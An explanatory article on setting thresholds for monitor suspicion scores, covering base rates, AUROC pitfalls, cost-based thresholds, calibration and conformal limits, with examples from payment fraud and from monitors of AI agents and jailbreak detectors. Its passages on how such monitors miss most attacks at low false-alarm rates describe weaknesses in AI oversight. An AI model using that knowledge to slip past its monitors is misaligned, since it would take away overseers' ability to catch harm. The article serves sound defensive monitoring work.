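# Turning monitor suspicion scores into audits, blocks and shutdowns

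## Scores, thresholds and the rarity of real violations

Banks, online platforms, tax authorities and AI companies run automated monitors because they handle far more activity than people could read. A monitor is a classifier, a model or a set of rules that gives each case a suspicion score, which estimates how likely or how serious a violation is. A case may be a payment, a message, an account, or a session in which an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a code editor) carries out a task. Someone then has to decide what should happen at which score, usually by setting a threshold at which they intervene. A case whose score crosses the threshold is called a flag.

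Most of the difficulty comes from how rare real violations are. A monitor can classify nearly every case correctly, and nearly all of its flags can still be false alarms.

### What the number is

Some monitors output a probability. Llama Guard, a language model that screens conversations, assigns a probability to the verdict "safe", and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses that probability directly as a score. Other monitors give a rating from 0 to 100, or a severity level. Still others are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. A probe's raw output often has no natural unit.

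The form of the score affects what an operator can do with it. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, had the open model QwQ-32B judge whether texts were safe and state its confidence from 0 to 100. They also recorded the probability that the model assigned to the verdict word. The two scores mostly ranked texts in the same order. But at thresholds that flagged 1% of the safe texts, the word probabilities caught 30.6% of the unsafe ones, while the stated ratings caught 10.0%. On several test sets the ratings caught none. This is probably because many texts shared the same top rating, and no threshold can separate texts with the same score.

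People can read a calibrated score as a probability, so about one in ten cases scored 10% is harmful. Many scores are not calibrated, so 0.9 from one monitor may mean something quite different from 0.9 from another. Even when a score is calibrated, people must still decide what action it justifies. A 10% chance of fraud might justify calling the cardholder but not closing the account.

Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that operators deploy a score together with an aggregation rule and a threshold. An agent's session may contain many steps, each with its own score, and a common rule flags the session if any step crosses the threshold. Under this rule, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps will wrongly flag about 40% of harmless ten-step sessions, if its errors are independent. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it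 is measured per step, per session or per account.

### Audits, blocks and shutdowns

An audit is a closer examination of one case by a person or a stronger model, and it takes reviewing time or computing power. The case proceeds without waiting for the audit, so a needless audit does the user little harm beyond some loss of privacy. But this also means an audit may come too late. A reviewer who examines a fraudulent payment the next morning may not be able to recover the money.

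A block stops a single action, message or payment. The disruption to the user is immediate but often reversible, since the customer can try another card or the agent's owner can approve the action by hand. Some losses are permanent, such as a sale lost because the customer bought elsewhere. Operators can also soften a block. Radar, the payments company Stripe's fraud monitor, either blocks a risky payment or diverts it to additional security checks. Stripe's *How we built it* (2023) reports that this decision takes under 100 milliseconds.

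A shutdown ends a whole session, account, process or deployment, including any harmless activity in it. Reversing it is slow and often incomplete. An operator can reopen an account in a minute but can't restore half-finished work or a week of missed orders. A suspicion score that easily justifies an audit may therefore be much too low to justify a shutdown, so one monitor will often need several thresholds.

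### Counting the errors

Five quantities describe how a thresholded monitor performs:

- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are really harmful.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The miss rate is one minus recall.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are really harmful.
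- The **operating point** is the pair of recall and false positive rate that a given threshold produces.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to mix up. A false positive rate of 1% means that 1 in 100 harmless cases raises a flag. It does not mean that 1 in 100 flags is false. To get from one to the other, one needs the base rate. Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

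precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top of the fraction counts harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the bottom counts everything it flags.

Moving the threshold changes recall and the false positive rate together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nothing crosses it, and ends in the top right, where everything does. A monitor that scores at random follows the diagonal. A better monitor has a curve that climbs more steeply from the left, whereas changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates the trade-off with a rule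 that classifies anything with a big red nose as a clown, which detects every clown but also falsely flags Rudolph the reindeer.

### A million sessions a day

In this fictional example, a company runs 1,000,000 AI agent sessions a day. Of these, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless, so the base rate of harm is 1 in 10,000. The company has one monitor and is considering three thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
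|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 90 | 10 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Middle | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 30 | about 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Strict | 40% | 0.01% | 40 | 60 | about 100 | 29% |

The loose threshold catches 90 of the 100 harmful sessions, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which adds 9,999 false flags. A reviewer would open about 112 flags for each real violation. That figure falls to about 15 at the middle threshold and 3.5 at the strict one, but the strict threshold misses 60 of the harmful sessions.

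Better recall would barely improve precision. If the loose threshold caught all 100 harmful sessions, its precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.0%. A large improvement requires far fewer false positives. For half the flags to be real at 40% recall, the monitor could wrongly flag only 1 harmless session in 25,000.

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds about 9,000 flags, of which 20 are real. That is roughly 1 in 450, or 0.2%, so the average precision of 0.9% overstates how accurate the extra flags are.

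Violations are also rare in real systems. Stripe puts payment fraud at around 1 in 1,000 payments, ten times the rate in the example, and says Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Those rounded figures imply about 1,000 fraudulent payments and 1,000 wrongly blocked ones in every million. Even if Radar stopped every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

AI companies have published less. OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents, and according to the trade outlet SecurityBrief, it covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions raised alerts of moderate severity, many from staff deliberately testing the monitor, and no real session reached the highest level. That is fewer than 1 alert per 10,000 sessions, so the false positive rate at the moderate level must be below 0.01%, no higher than the strict threshold's.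 Recall is much harder to judge because, although the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, nobody knows how many incidents both missed.

### The base-rate fallacy

The chance that a flag is right depends on how rare harmful cases are, as well as on the monitor's error rates. People who hear "90% recall, 1% false positives" tend to ignore that rarity and assume that a flag is probably right, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour by AI models, traces the idea to 1973 work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

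Axelsson first stated the problem for alarm systems in the 1999 paper, then published a journal version in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. It opens with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. These numbers are almost identical to those for the loose threshold above.

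Axelsson then applied the same reasoning to intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in computer logs. He considered a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. The site suffers two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. With a more believable recall of 70%, 58% are real. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real even with perfect recall, or about 50 false alarms for each real one. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by its false positive rate, not by its ability to recognise attacks.

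The absence of an alarm is just as easy to misread. When a detector raises no alarm, there is almost certainly no intrusion, but this would be true of a useless detector too, because intrusions are so rare. In the running example, a session that passes under the strict threshold has a 99.994% probability of being harmless, but that probability was already 99.99% before anyone looked at its score.

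Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were guesses, since hardly anyone had measured how often intrusions happened, but the conclusion would change only if intrusions were very common. Several detectors of the day had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to the target, but Axelsson doubted that their test results would carry over to live networks. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the field still had no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

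Research on AI agents is repeating the pattern. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, between 16% and 86% of cases were bad, and no evaluation varied that share. They also tested their own detectors, one of which had a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19% at a fixed threshold. Half the sessions in their test data were attacks, which gives a precision of about 80%. With attacks in 2% of sessions, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for each true one, and at 0.1% its precision would be 0.4%.

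The false positive rate depends on the mix of harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A company whose legitimate users do unusual things should expect precision at the low end of that range.

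### Why accuracy and the area under the curve mislead

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor gets right, is nearly useless here. In the running example, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, which beats the strict threshold (99.98%), the middle one (99.9%) and the loose one (99.0%). Balanced accuracy, which averages recall with the share of harmless cases left alone, has the opposite fault. It ranks the loose threshold first, at 94.5%, though more than 99% of that threshold's flags are false. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper from the organisers of a medical-imaging challenge on early signs of cancer in the gullet, warns about both measures for this reason.

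Researchers most often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, and it averages over every possible threshold, most of which no operator would use. All three thresholds in the example lie in the leftmost hundredth of the ROC plot, which can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A monitor could therefore catch nothing at false positive rates up to 1%, catch everything above that, and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

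A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a language model to produce what it would otherwise refuse) on four language models and twelve families of attack. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.962, caught 17% of the attacks on average when the threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate, and no detector caught more than 42%. A small shift in the threshold can also change recall sharply. For one detector and one family of attack, recall rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

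Gao reports a starker case, in which a probe on an AI agent had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC ranked single attempts while the alarm rule grouped ten attempts at the same task. The sample of 38 cases is also small. In another of Gao's experiments, a training method that lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 improved recall at the 10% false-alarm setting. A variant aimed at 5% made recall worse, so the approach doesn't reliably help, but the first result shows that the monitor with the highest AUROC can have lower recall than another monitor at the threshold in use.

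A classifier's accuracy can also improve while its recall at low false positive rates gets worse. Chegini and colleagues trained a small language model to classify texts as safe or unsafe. When it reasoned in writing before its verdict, its accuracy rose, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 13.8%, against 40.0% without the reasoning. Reasoning pushed the scores towards the extremes. In one example, the probability the model gave that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Raising the threshold cannot remove errors made with that much confidence, because they score as high as the true detections. The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the top end of the scores still needs its own test.

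Some researchers now measure performance only over the useful part of the curve. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) computes the area on a logarithmic scale for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, partly because recall at a single threshold is noisy. The lower end of this range is the middle threshold of the running example, so the strict threshold is left out. Measuring lower rates takes a lot of harmless data. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a tester has to run about 10,000 harmless cases to expect one false flag, and Tehabsim and colleagues measured their false positive rate on 500.

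## Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

An operator who can assign a cost to each kind of error can calculate the threshold. This method, called cost-sensitive classification, needs only easy arithmetic, but its inputs are often poor. The usual reference is a short paper by the computer scientist Charles Elkan.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a monitor gives a case a probability *p* of being harmful, and the operator can either block it or let it through. Blocking is a mistake if the case is harmless, which has probability 1 − *p*. Call the cost of that mistake C_FP, for false positive. Letting the case through is a mistake if it is harmful, and the cost of that miss is C_FN, for false negative. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

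(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false block cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a miss costs 99 times as much, the threshold is 1%, and the operator should block many cases that are probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

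In the running example of a million sessions a day, suppose that a false block costs $5 and a miss costs $2,000. The break-even probability is then 5/2,005, or about 0.25%.

This calculation assumes that the operator knows both costs, that the score is calibrated, and that a block prevents all of the harm. If half of the blocked attackers succeed on a second attempt, a correct block saves $1,000 on average instead of $2,000, and the threshold doubles to about 0.5%. Correct decisions may have costs too, such as the time someone spends closing a case. Elkan's full formula accounts for these by counting only how much more each mistake costs than the correct decision.

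### The slope of the ROC curve

An operator can also find the best threshold from the monitor's error rates, without calibrated scores. For the three thresholds in the running example, the daily costs are:

| Threshold | Cost of misses | Cost of false blocks | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10 × $2,000 = $20,000 | 10,000 × $5 = $50,000 | about $70,000 |
| Middle | 30 × $2,000 = $60,000 | 1,000 × $5 = $5,000 | about $65,000 |
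| Strict | 60 × $2,000 = $120,000 | 100 × $5 = $500 | about $120,500 |

The middle threshold wins. Having no monitor at all would cost $200,000.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, put the same comparison on the ROC plot. Two operating points have equal expected cost when the line between them has the slope

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (C_FP / C_FN)

where *b* is the base rate. Lowering the threshold pays for as long as the curve climbs more steeply than this. In the running example the required slope is 9,999 × 0.0025, or about 25. Going from strict to middle raises recall by 30 percentage points and the false positive rate by 0.09 points, a slope of 333, so that step is well worth taking. Going from middle to loose gains 20 points of recall for 0.9 points of false positives. That slope is only 22, so the operator should stop at the middle threshold.

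This threshold is cheapest by only a narrow margin, and a small change in the costs can make another one cheaper. If a miss cost more than about $2,250, the loose threshold would be cheapest, and if it cost less than $150, the strict one would be. The base rate matters too. If harmful sessions doubled to 200 a day and both costs stayed the same, the required slope would halve to 12.5 and the loose threshold would be cheapest.

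The middle threshold is the best of the three whenever a miss costs between 30 and 450 times as much as a false block, so the operator does not need a precise figure within that range. Two managers who put a miss at $500 and $2,000 can agree on the threshold while still disagreeing about the cost. Provost and Fawcett designed their method for this kind of imprecision. They draw the outer boundary (the convex hull) around the ROC curves of all available monitors and discard any monitor whose curve never touches it, because no combination of costs and base rate would make that monitor the best choice.

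The slope also shows that the break-even probability should be compared with the precision of the flags a looser threshold adds, not the average precision of all its flags. At the loose threshold, 0.9% of all flags are real, well above the 0.25% needed to justify a block, but only 0.22% of the flags it adds to the middle threshold are real. Using the average, an operator would choose the loose threshold and lose about $5,000 a day compared with the middle one.

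### One score, several actions

Each action has its own costs, so each needs its own threshold. Suppose the company can also have a stronger model audit a session for $0.50, and that this catches half of the harm in time. It can also shut down the account, which costs $500 if the user is innocent but prevents a further $3,000 of harm that a single block would not. Choosing the cheapest action at each probability gives:

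| Probability of harm | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | Do nothing |
| 0.05% to 0.45% | Audit |
| 0.45% to 14% | Block |
| Above 14% | Shutdown |

The threshold for blocking has risen from 0.25% to 0.45% because blocking now has to be better than a cheap audit, not just better than doing nothing. A shutdown likewise has to be better than a block, so only the extra harm it prevents counts as a benefit.

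The right threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card-payment example, the bank earns 2% of each legitimate payment it approves and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%.

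Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore (2023), researchers at JP Morgan, tested a simple version of this idea in *Value Detection Rate*. They ranked payments by the probability of fraud multiplied by the amount, and compared this with ranking by probability alone. On two public datasets, inspecting the same share of payments caught more fraudulent money when the ranking included the amount. They did not count the cost of inspecting legitimate payments, which a full cost rule would include.

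### Turning scores into probabilities

The break-even rule requires a calibrated probability, and few monitors produce one. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021) lists modern neural networks among several common types of model whose scores are often miscalibrated from the start.

One cause is that developers often train a monitor on data with a far higher share of harmful cases than real use. Elkan derived a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm). The operator multiplies the monitor's odds by the odds of harm in real use, then divides by the odds of harm in the training data. If half the training cases were harmful and the real base rate is 1 in 10,000, a score of 99% corresponds to a true probability of about 1%. The 0.25% threshold from the running example corresponds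 to a raw score of about 96%. The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, so harmful cases in real use must look like those in training.

Overconfidence is another cause. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models that screen prompts and replies. It measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its share of correct verdicts across groups of cases with similar confidence. The smallest average gap for any model was 14 percentage points on prompts and 11 on replies. Several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. On jailbreak prompts, one model classified very well and still had a gap of 35 points. These guard models are now old, but the result shows that a monitor can classify well and still estimate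 probabilities poorly.

Asking a language model to state its confidence gives mixed results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models from 2025 or earlier stated an average confidence of 88% in answers that were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions. On the hardest version of a task about life expectancy, they stated 34% when the true chance was below 10%. Many of the models also gave round numbers almost every time, which produces tied scores.

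Some later models did better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome. The best two scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five did worse than someone who guesses at random on four-choice questions and always states 25%. In both studies, models judged their own quiz answers, so neither study shows how well a model estimates the chance that someone else is committing fraud.

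An operator can correct a miscalibrated score with a set of labelled cases that the developers kept out of training. The two common methods are Platt scaling and isotonic regression. In the version of Platt scaling described in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the corrected probability is

σ(*a* × logit(*p*) + *c*)

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, and *a* and *c* are constants chosen to make the observed labels as likely as possible. An *a* below 1 moves extreme scores toward 50%, and *c* shifts all scores up or down. With *a* = 0.5 and *c* = −3, a raw score of 99% becomes 33% and a raw score of 50% becomes 5%. If the scores were already calibrated, the fit gives *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, which leaves them unchanged.

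Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. It does this by merging neighbouring groups of cases whenever the lower-scoring group contains the larger share of harmful ones. Because it assumes no particular curve, it is more flexible than Platt scaling, but it can fit the noise in a small sample, and it gives every score on the same step the same probability. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents, uses Platt scaling for these reasons, though the two methods performed almost equally on its 128 test cases. Both methods worked well in *SIRF* (2026), a study of a model that screens online content, where Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 17.6 to 2.9 percentage points and isotonic regression cut it to 3.4.

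Neither method makes a monitor better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. Platt scaling keeps the ranking the same, so an operator who always flags the top 1% of scores will flag the same cases. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found that Platt scaling changed no rank-based decision in 88 comparisons on altered images. With a fixed cut-off of 90%, however, the scaling reduced the error rate among accepted cases from 7.9% to 5.4% on one dataset.

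The published calibration figures are also little help in judging the low probabilities that matter for rare harms. Researchers usually sort scores into ten equal ranges, so all scores from 0% to 10% are grouped together. A monitor could overstate a 0.25% risk tenfold and barely change the calibration figure. A proper check takes many labels, since an operator would need to label about 10,000 cases scored near 0.25% to expect 25 harmful ones.

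It is often easier to skip calibration and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on labelled data, as in the table of daily costs. Elkan recommended this for models that rank cases well but give poor probabilities. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) compared this approach with the fixed break-even rule on a system that either routes a support ticket automatically or defers it. In seven setups that used prompted language models, the break-even rule deferred every ticket because the confidence scores carried too little information. Thresholds chosen on labelled data reduced the estimated cost for all four classifiers trained for the task. The labelled data must have a realistic base rate, or the operator must reweight it.

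### Payment fraud, where the costs are best known

Card payments suit the cost rule unusually well, because each payment has a known amount and cardholders' disputes reveal many of the frauds. Suppose a shop pays $80 for an item and sells it for $100. Declining a good customer loses the $20 profit. Accepting a stolen card loses the $80 item and, say, a $15 dispute fee. The shop should decline when the probability of fraud exceeds 20/115, or about 17%. If its profit on the $100 sale were only $5, the threshold would be about 4%. Similarly, *How can I find the balance between conversion and fraud prevention?*, from the payments company Adyen, recommends the company's most aggressive blocking level to businesses where one fraud wipes out the gain from many genuine sales.

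Stripe's fraud monitor, Radar, scores payments from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, merchants choose between settings that maximise protection, balance risk and revenue, or maximise revenue. Before a merchant switches, Stripe uses the last four months of payments to estimate how much fraud the new setting would block and how many payments it would accept. Merchants can therefore choose an operating point without specifying a cost ratio.

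Radar also has separate scores for different outcomes, such as a fraudulent payment and a formal dispute, each with its own threshold. When a merchant is under attack, Stripe can temporarily block more payments, because a real score may take time to reflect the higher rate of fraud. A perfectly calibrated score would not need this adjustment, since its probabilities would rise with the base rate.

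Stripe says that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. It did not state Radar's recall, but at those rates a recall of 80% would give a precision of 44%, and a recall of 50% would give 33%. Stripe is also describing its own product, and wrong blocks are hard to count. Nobody learns whether the cardholder would have disputed a blocked payment unless the company deliberately lets through a sample of payments it would otherwise block.

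Stripe published both precision and recall for a related product, aimed at businesses that issue cards, on a page it has since marked as deprecated. The fraud prevention setting had a precision of 10–15% and a recall of 25–30%, while the balanced setting had a precision of 15–20% and a recall of 20–25%. Taking the midpoints, only about 5% of the extra flags at the fraud prevention setting were real fraud, less than half that setting's average precision. Those extra blocks would pay off only if a fraud cost at least 17 times as much as a wrongly declined purchase.

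Merchants report far more false declines than Stripe does. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), 65% of merchants estimated that they wrongly reject between 2% and 10% of online orders. Mattei and Inhofe (2024) surveyed 200 American and British merchants for *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends* and put false declines at 1.51% of sales. These figures are not directly comparable with Stripe's, because merchants also reject orders through their own rules and manual reviews, and many are guessing.

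Mattei and Inhofe forecast that false declines would cost merchants nearly $265 billion in lost sales by 2027, about six times the roughly $44 billion forecast for net fraud losses. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a lost sale costs the merchant its profit margin, not the full price. At a 10% margin, false declines would cost about $26 billion, less than fraud. The cost also depends on whether the customer buys again with another card or never returns. Elkan warned that it is easy to measure different kinds of error from different baselines, as this comparison does.

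Even the cost of a fraud is uncertain. In *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud*, Showalter and Wu (2019) used a survey estimate that each dollar of fraud costs a company $2.40, not counting the cost to the cardholder. They also found that the F1 score, a popular combination of precision and recall, was uncorrelated with the money a monitor saved.

### When the cost of a miss is disputed or unbounded

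Suppose the harmful sessions in the running example are attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Most would probably fail even if they weren't blocked, but one success might kill thousands of people, so estimates of the cost of a miss could differ by a factor of a million. As that cost rises, the break-even probability falls towards zero. Once a miss costs more than about $495,000, blocking all million sessions is cheaper than using any of the three thresholds. But the $5 estimate for a false block no longer holds at that point, because blocking every session shuts down the service.

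Some developers avoid the estimate by setting the threshold low enough to catch every known harmful case. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) calls this a "pessimistic threshold" and places it at the lowest score of any harmful example in the dataset. New harmful cases could still score below it, and one mislabelled example could lower the threshold so far that the monitor flags nearly everything.

Any threshold implies a cost ratio, even if nobody has named the costs. Someone who blocks at a calibrated probability *p* acts as if a miss were (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a false block. The common default of 50% implies that the two are equally bad. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) criticises that default for another reason: two guard models had their best F1 scores at a threshold of about 10%. Another convention is to choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is recall minus the false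 positive rate. This amounts to a required slope of 1, so at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 it implies that a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false block, which few people who use it are likely to have intended.

A company can use the implied ratio to find thresholds that nobody would defend, though not to work out what a catastrophe would cost. If it blocks suspected phishing at 2% and suspected weapons requests at 30%, it treats a missed phishing message as 49 times as bad as a false block and a missed weapons request as only about twice as bad. At least one of those thresholds is wrong unless false blocks do far more damage for weapons requests or the scores are not calibrated. A company that cannot agree on a ratio may still agree on a limit for one kind of error. It can also use a cheaper action, such as auditing, at low scores. Auditing all one million daily sessions at $0.50 each would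 cost $500,000 a day, a tenth of the cost of blocking them.

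## Setting a threshold to keep errors under a limit

A company may know how many innocent users it is willing to disturb even if it can't quantify the harm of a missed weapons request. It can then set a maximum false positive rate and choose the threshold with the highest recall within that limit. This is called the Neyman-Pearson approach, after the statisticians who developed the same idea for hypothesis testing. In the running example of a million sessions a day, a limit of 0.1% gives the middle threshold, with 70% recall, and a limit of 0.01% gives the strict threshold, with 40% recall.

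A threshold set to keep errors under a limit still implies a cost ratio, but the company only has to justify one number, the limit, which often comes from a practical constraint such as how many complaints the support staff can answer. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that a threshold chosen from costs doesn't guarantee a limit on either type of error.

An operator can limit misses instead. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) give the example of cancer diagnosis, where telling a sick patient that they are healthy is the worse mistake. A hospital would cap the rate of that error, then make false alarms as rare as possible within that cap.

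### Calibrating on held-out cases

To set a threshold under a false positive limit, an operator can proceed as follows:

1. Collect harmless sessions from the traffic the monitor will face, leaving out any that the developers used to train it.
2. Score each session exactly as the live system will. If one high-scoring step is enough to flag a session, the session's score is its highest step score.
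3. Sort the scores and find the lowest threshold that keeps false flags within the limit.
4. Run labelled harmful sessions through the monitor to measure recall at that threshold.
5. Freeze the threshold and check both error rates on fresh cases.

The third step needs a margin, because a threshold that exactly meets the limit on the sample will often exceed it on new data. With a 5% limit and 1,000 harmless sessions, such a threshold would flag 50 of them. Tong and colleagues tried this rule on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the true false positive rate was below 5% in only about half of them. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better. If the harmless cases in a sample happen to score low, the threshold will be too low, and this happens about as often as the reverse. The size of the margin depends on what kind of guarantee the operator wants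 to give.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Schirmer and colleagues describe two procedures. Their scores measure safety, so the formulas here are turned round to fit suspicion scores.

The first is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced. Let *n* be the number of harmless calibration cases, *F* the share of them that a threshold flags, and ε the limit. The operator takes the lowest threshold for which

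*n*/(*n* + 1) × *F* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε

If the threshold flags *k* of the *n* cases, the left side is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). The operator adds one imaginary case to the sample and counts it as a false alarm. This works because the next harmless session is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *n* + 1 scores, so its chance of landing in the top *k* + 1 places is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

The guarantee is that the false positive rate, averaged over all the calibration samples an operator might have drawn, is at most ε. The operator has only one sample, and the threshold set from it may give a false positive rate above ε.

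The second procedure uses an upper confidence bound. The operator also chooses δ, an acceptable probability of being wrong, such as 5%, and takes the lowest threshold for which

U(*k*, *n*, δ) ≤ ε

U is a pessimistic estimate of the true false positive rate. If the true rate were U, a sample of *n* cases would produce *k* or fewer false alarms with probability δ. With δ at 5%, at least 95% of possible calibration samples lead to a threshold that keeps the true false positive rate within the limit. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), the source of this method, recommends calculating U from the exact binomial distribution when each case is either an error or not. Schirmer and colleagues used a looser approximation, so their thresholds were slightly stricter than necessary.

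For a limit of 0.1%, the two procedures allow the following numbers of false flags in the calibration sample:

| Harmless sessions in the sample | Allowed by conformal risk control | Allowed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | no threshold qualifies |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 83 |

With 10,000 sessions and nine false flags, there is a 46% chance that the true rate is above 0.1%. Allowing only four false flags brings that chance below 5%, but it also raises the threshold, which lowers recall. With 100,000 sessions this loss of recall nearly disappears, so an operator with plenty of data may as well take the stronger guarantee.

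Conformal risk control only works for errors that never increase as the threshold moves in one direction. False positives qualify because raising the threshold can only remove flags, and misses qualify because lowering it can only add them. Precision doesn't qualify, because raising the threshold sometimes removes a larger share of the true flags than of the false ones. Neither formula can therefore directly guarantee that, say, at least half of all flags are real.

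### A single threshold against sequential tests

Schirmer and colleagues compared both procedures with a sequential test, a more elaborate kind of monitor that combines the scores from every step so far into one running measure of evidence. They used two versions of the method from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), one with a cut-off taken from theory and the other with a cut-off set on calibration data. All the monitors received the same scores.

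In the first experiment, a "violation" was a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%, while a separate model scored each step of their reasoning. All the single-threshold monitors and sequential tests kept false alarms within the limit, except the sequential test with the theoretical cut-off, which exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's answers. That test also had the highest power (recall) at low limits. The calibrated sequential test and the confidence-bound threshold had similar power, and conformal risk control did somewhat better than the confidence bound because it is less strict. The single thresholds raised their correct alarms about halfway through an answer, much earlier than the sequential tests.

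The second experiment used harmful content. The calibrated sequential test caught the most in red-teaming conversations, where people tried over several turns to get a language model to misbehave. The simple thresholds caught the most on FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, and were faster on both datasets.

Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite on speed. In their mathematics experiment, at a 30% limit, the sequential test stopped failing attempts after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative took at least 6.8. In a question-answering experiment with a 40% limit, it caught 78% of failures, compared with 36% for a single threshold with a confidence bound. Part of the disagreement may come from how each group measured delay. Schirmer and colleagues averaged it only over the failures that a monitor caught, so a monitor looks slower if it also catches difficult cases late. Neither group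 shows that one method is generally better, and a single threshold is much easier to build and explain.

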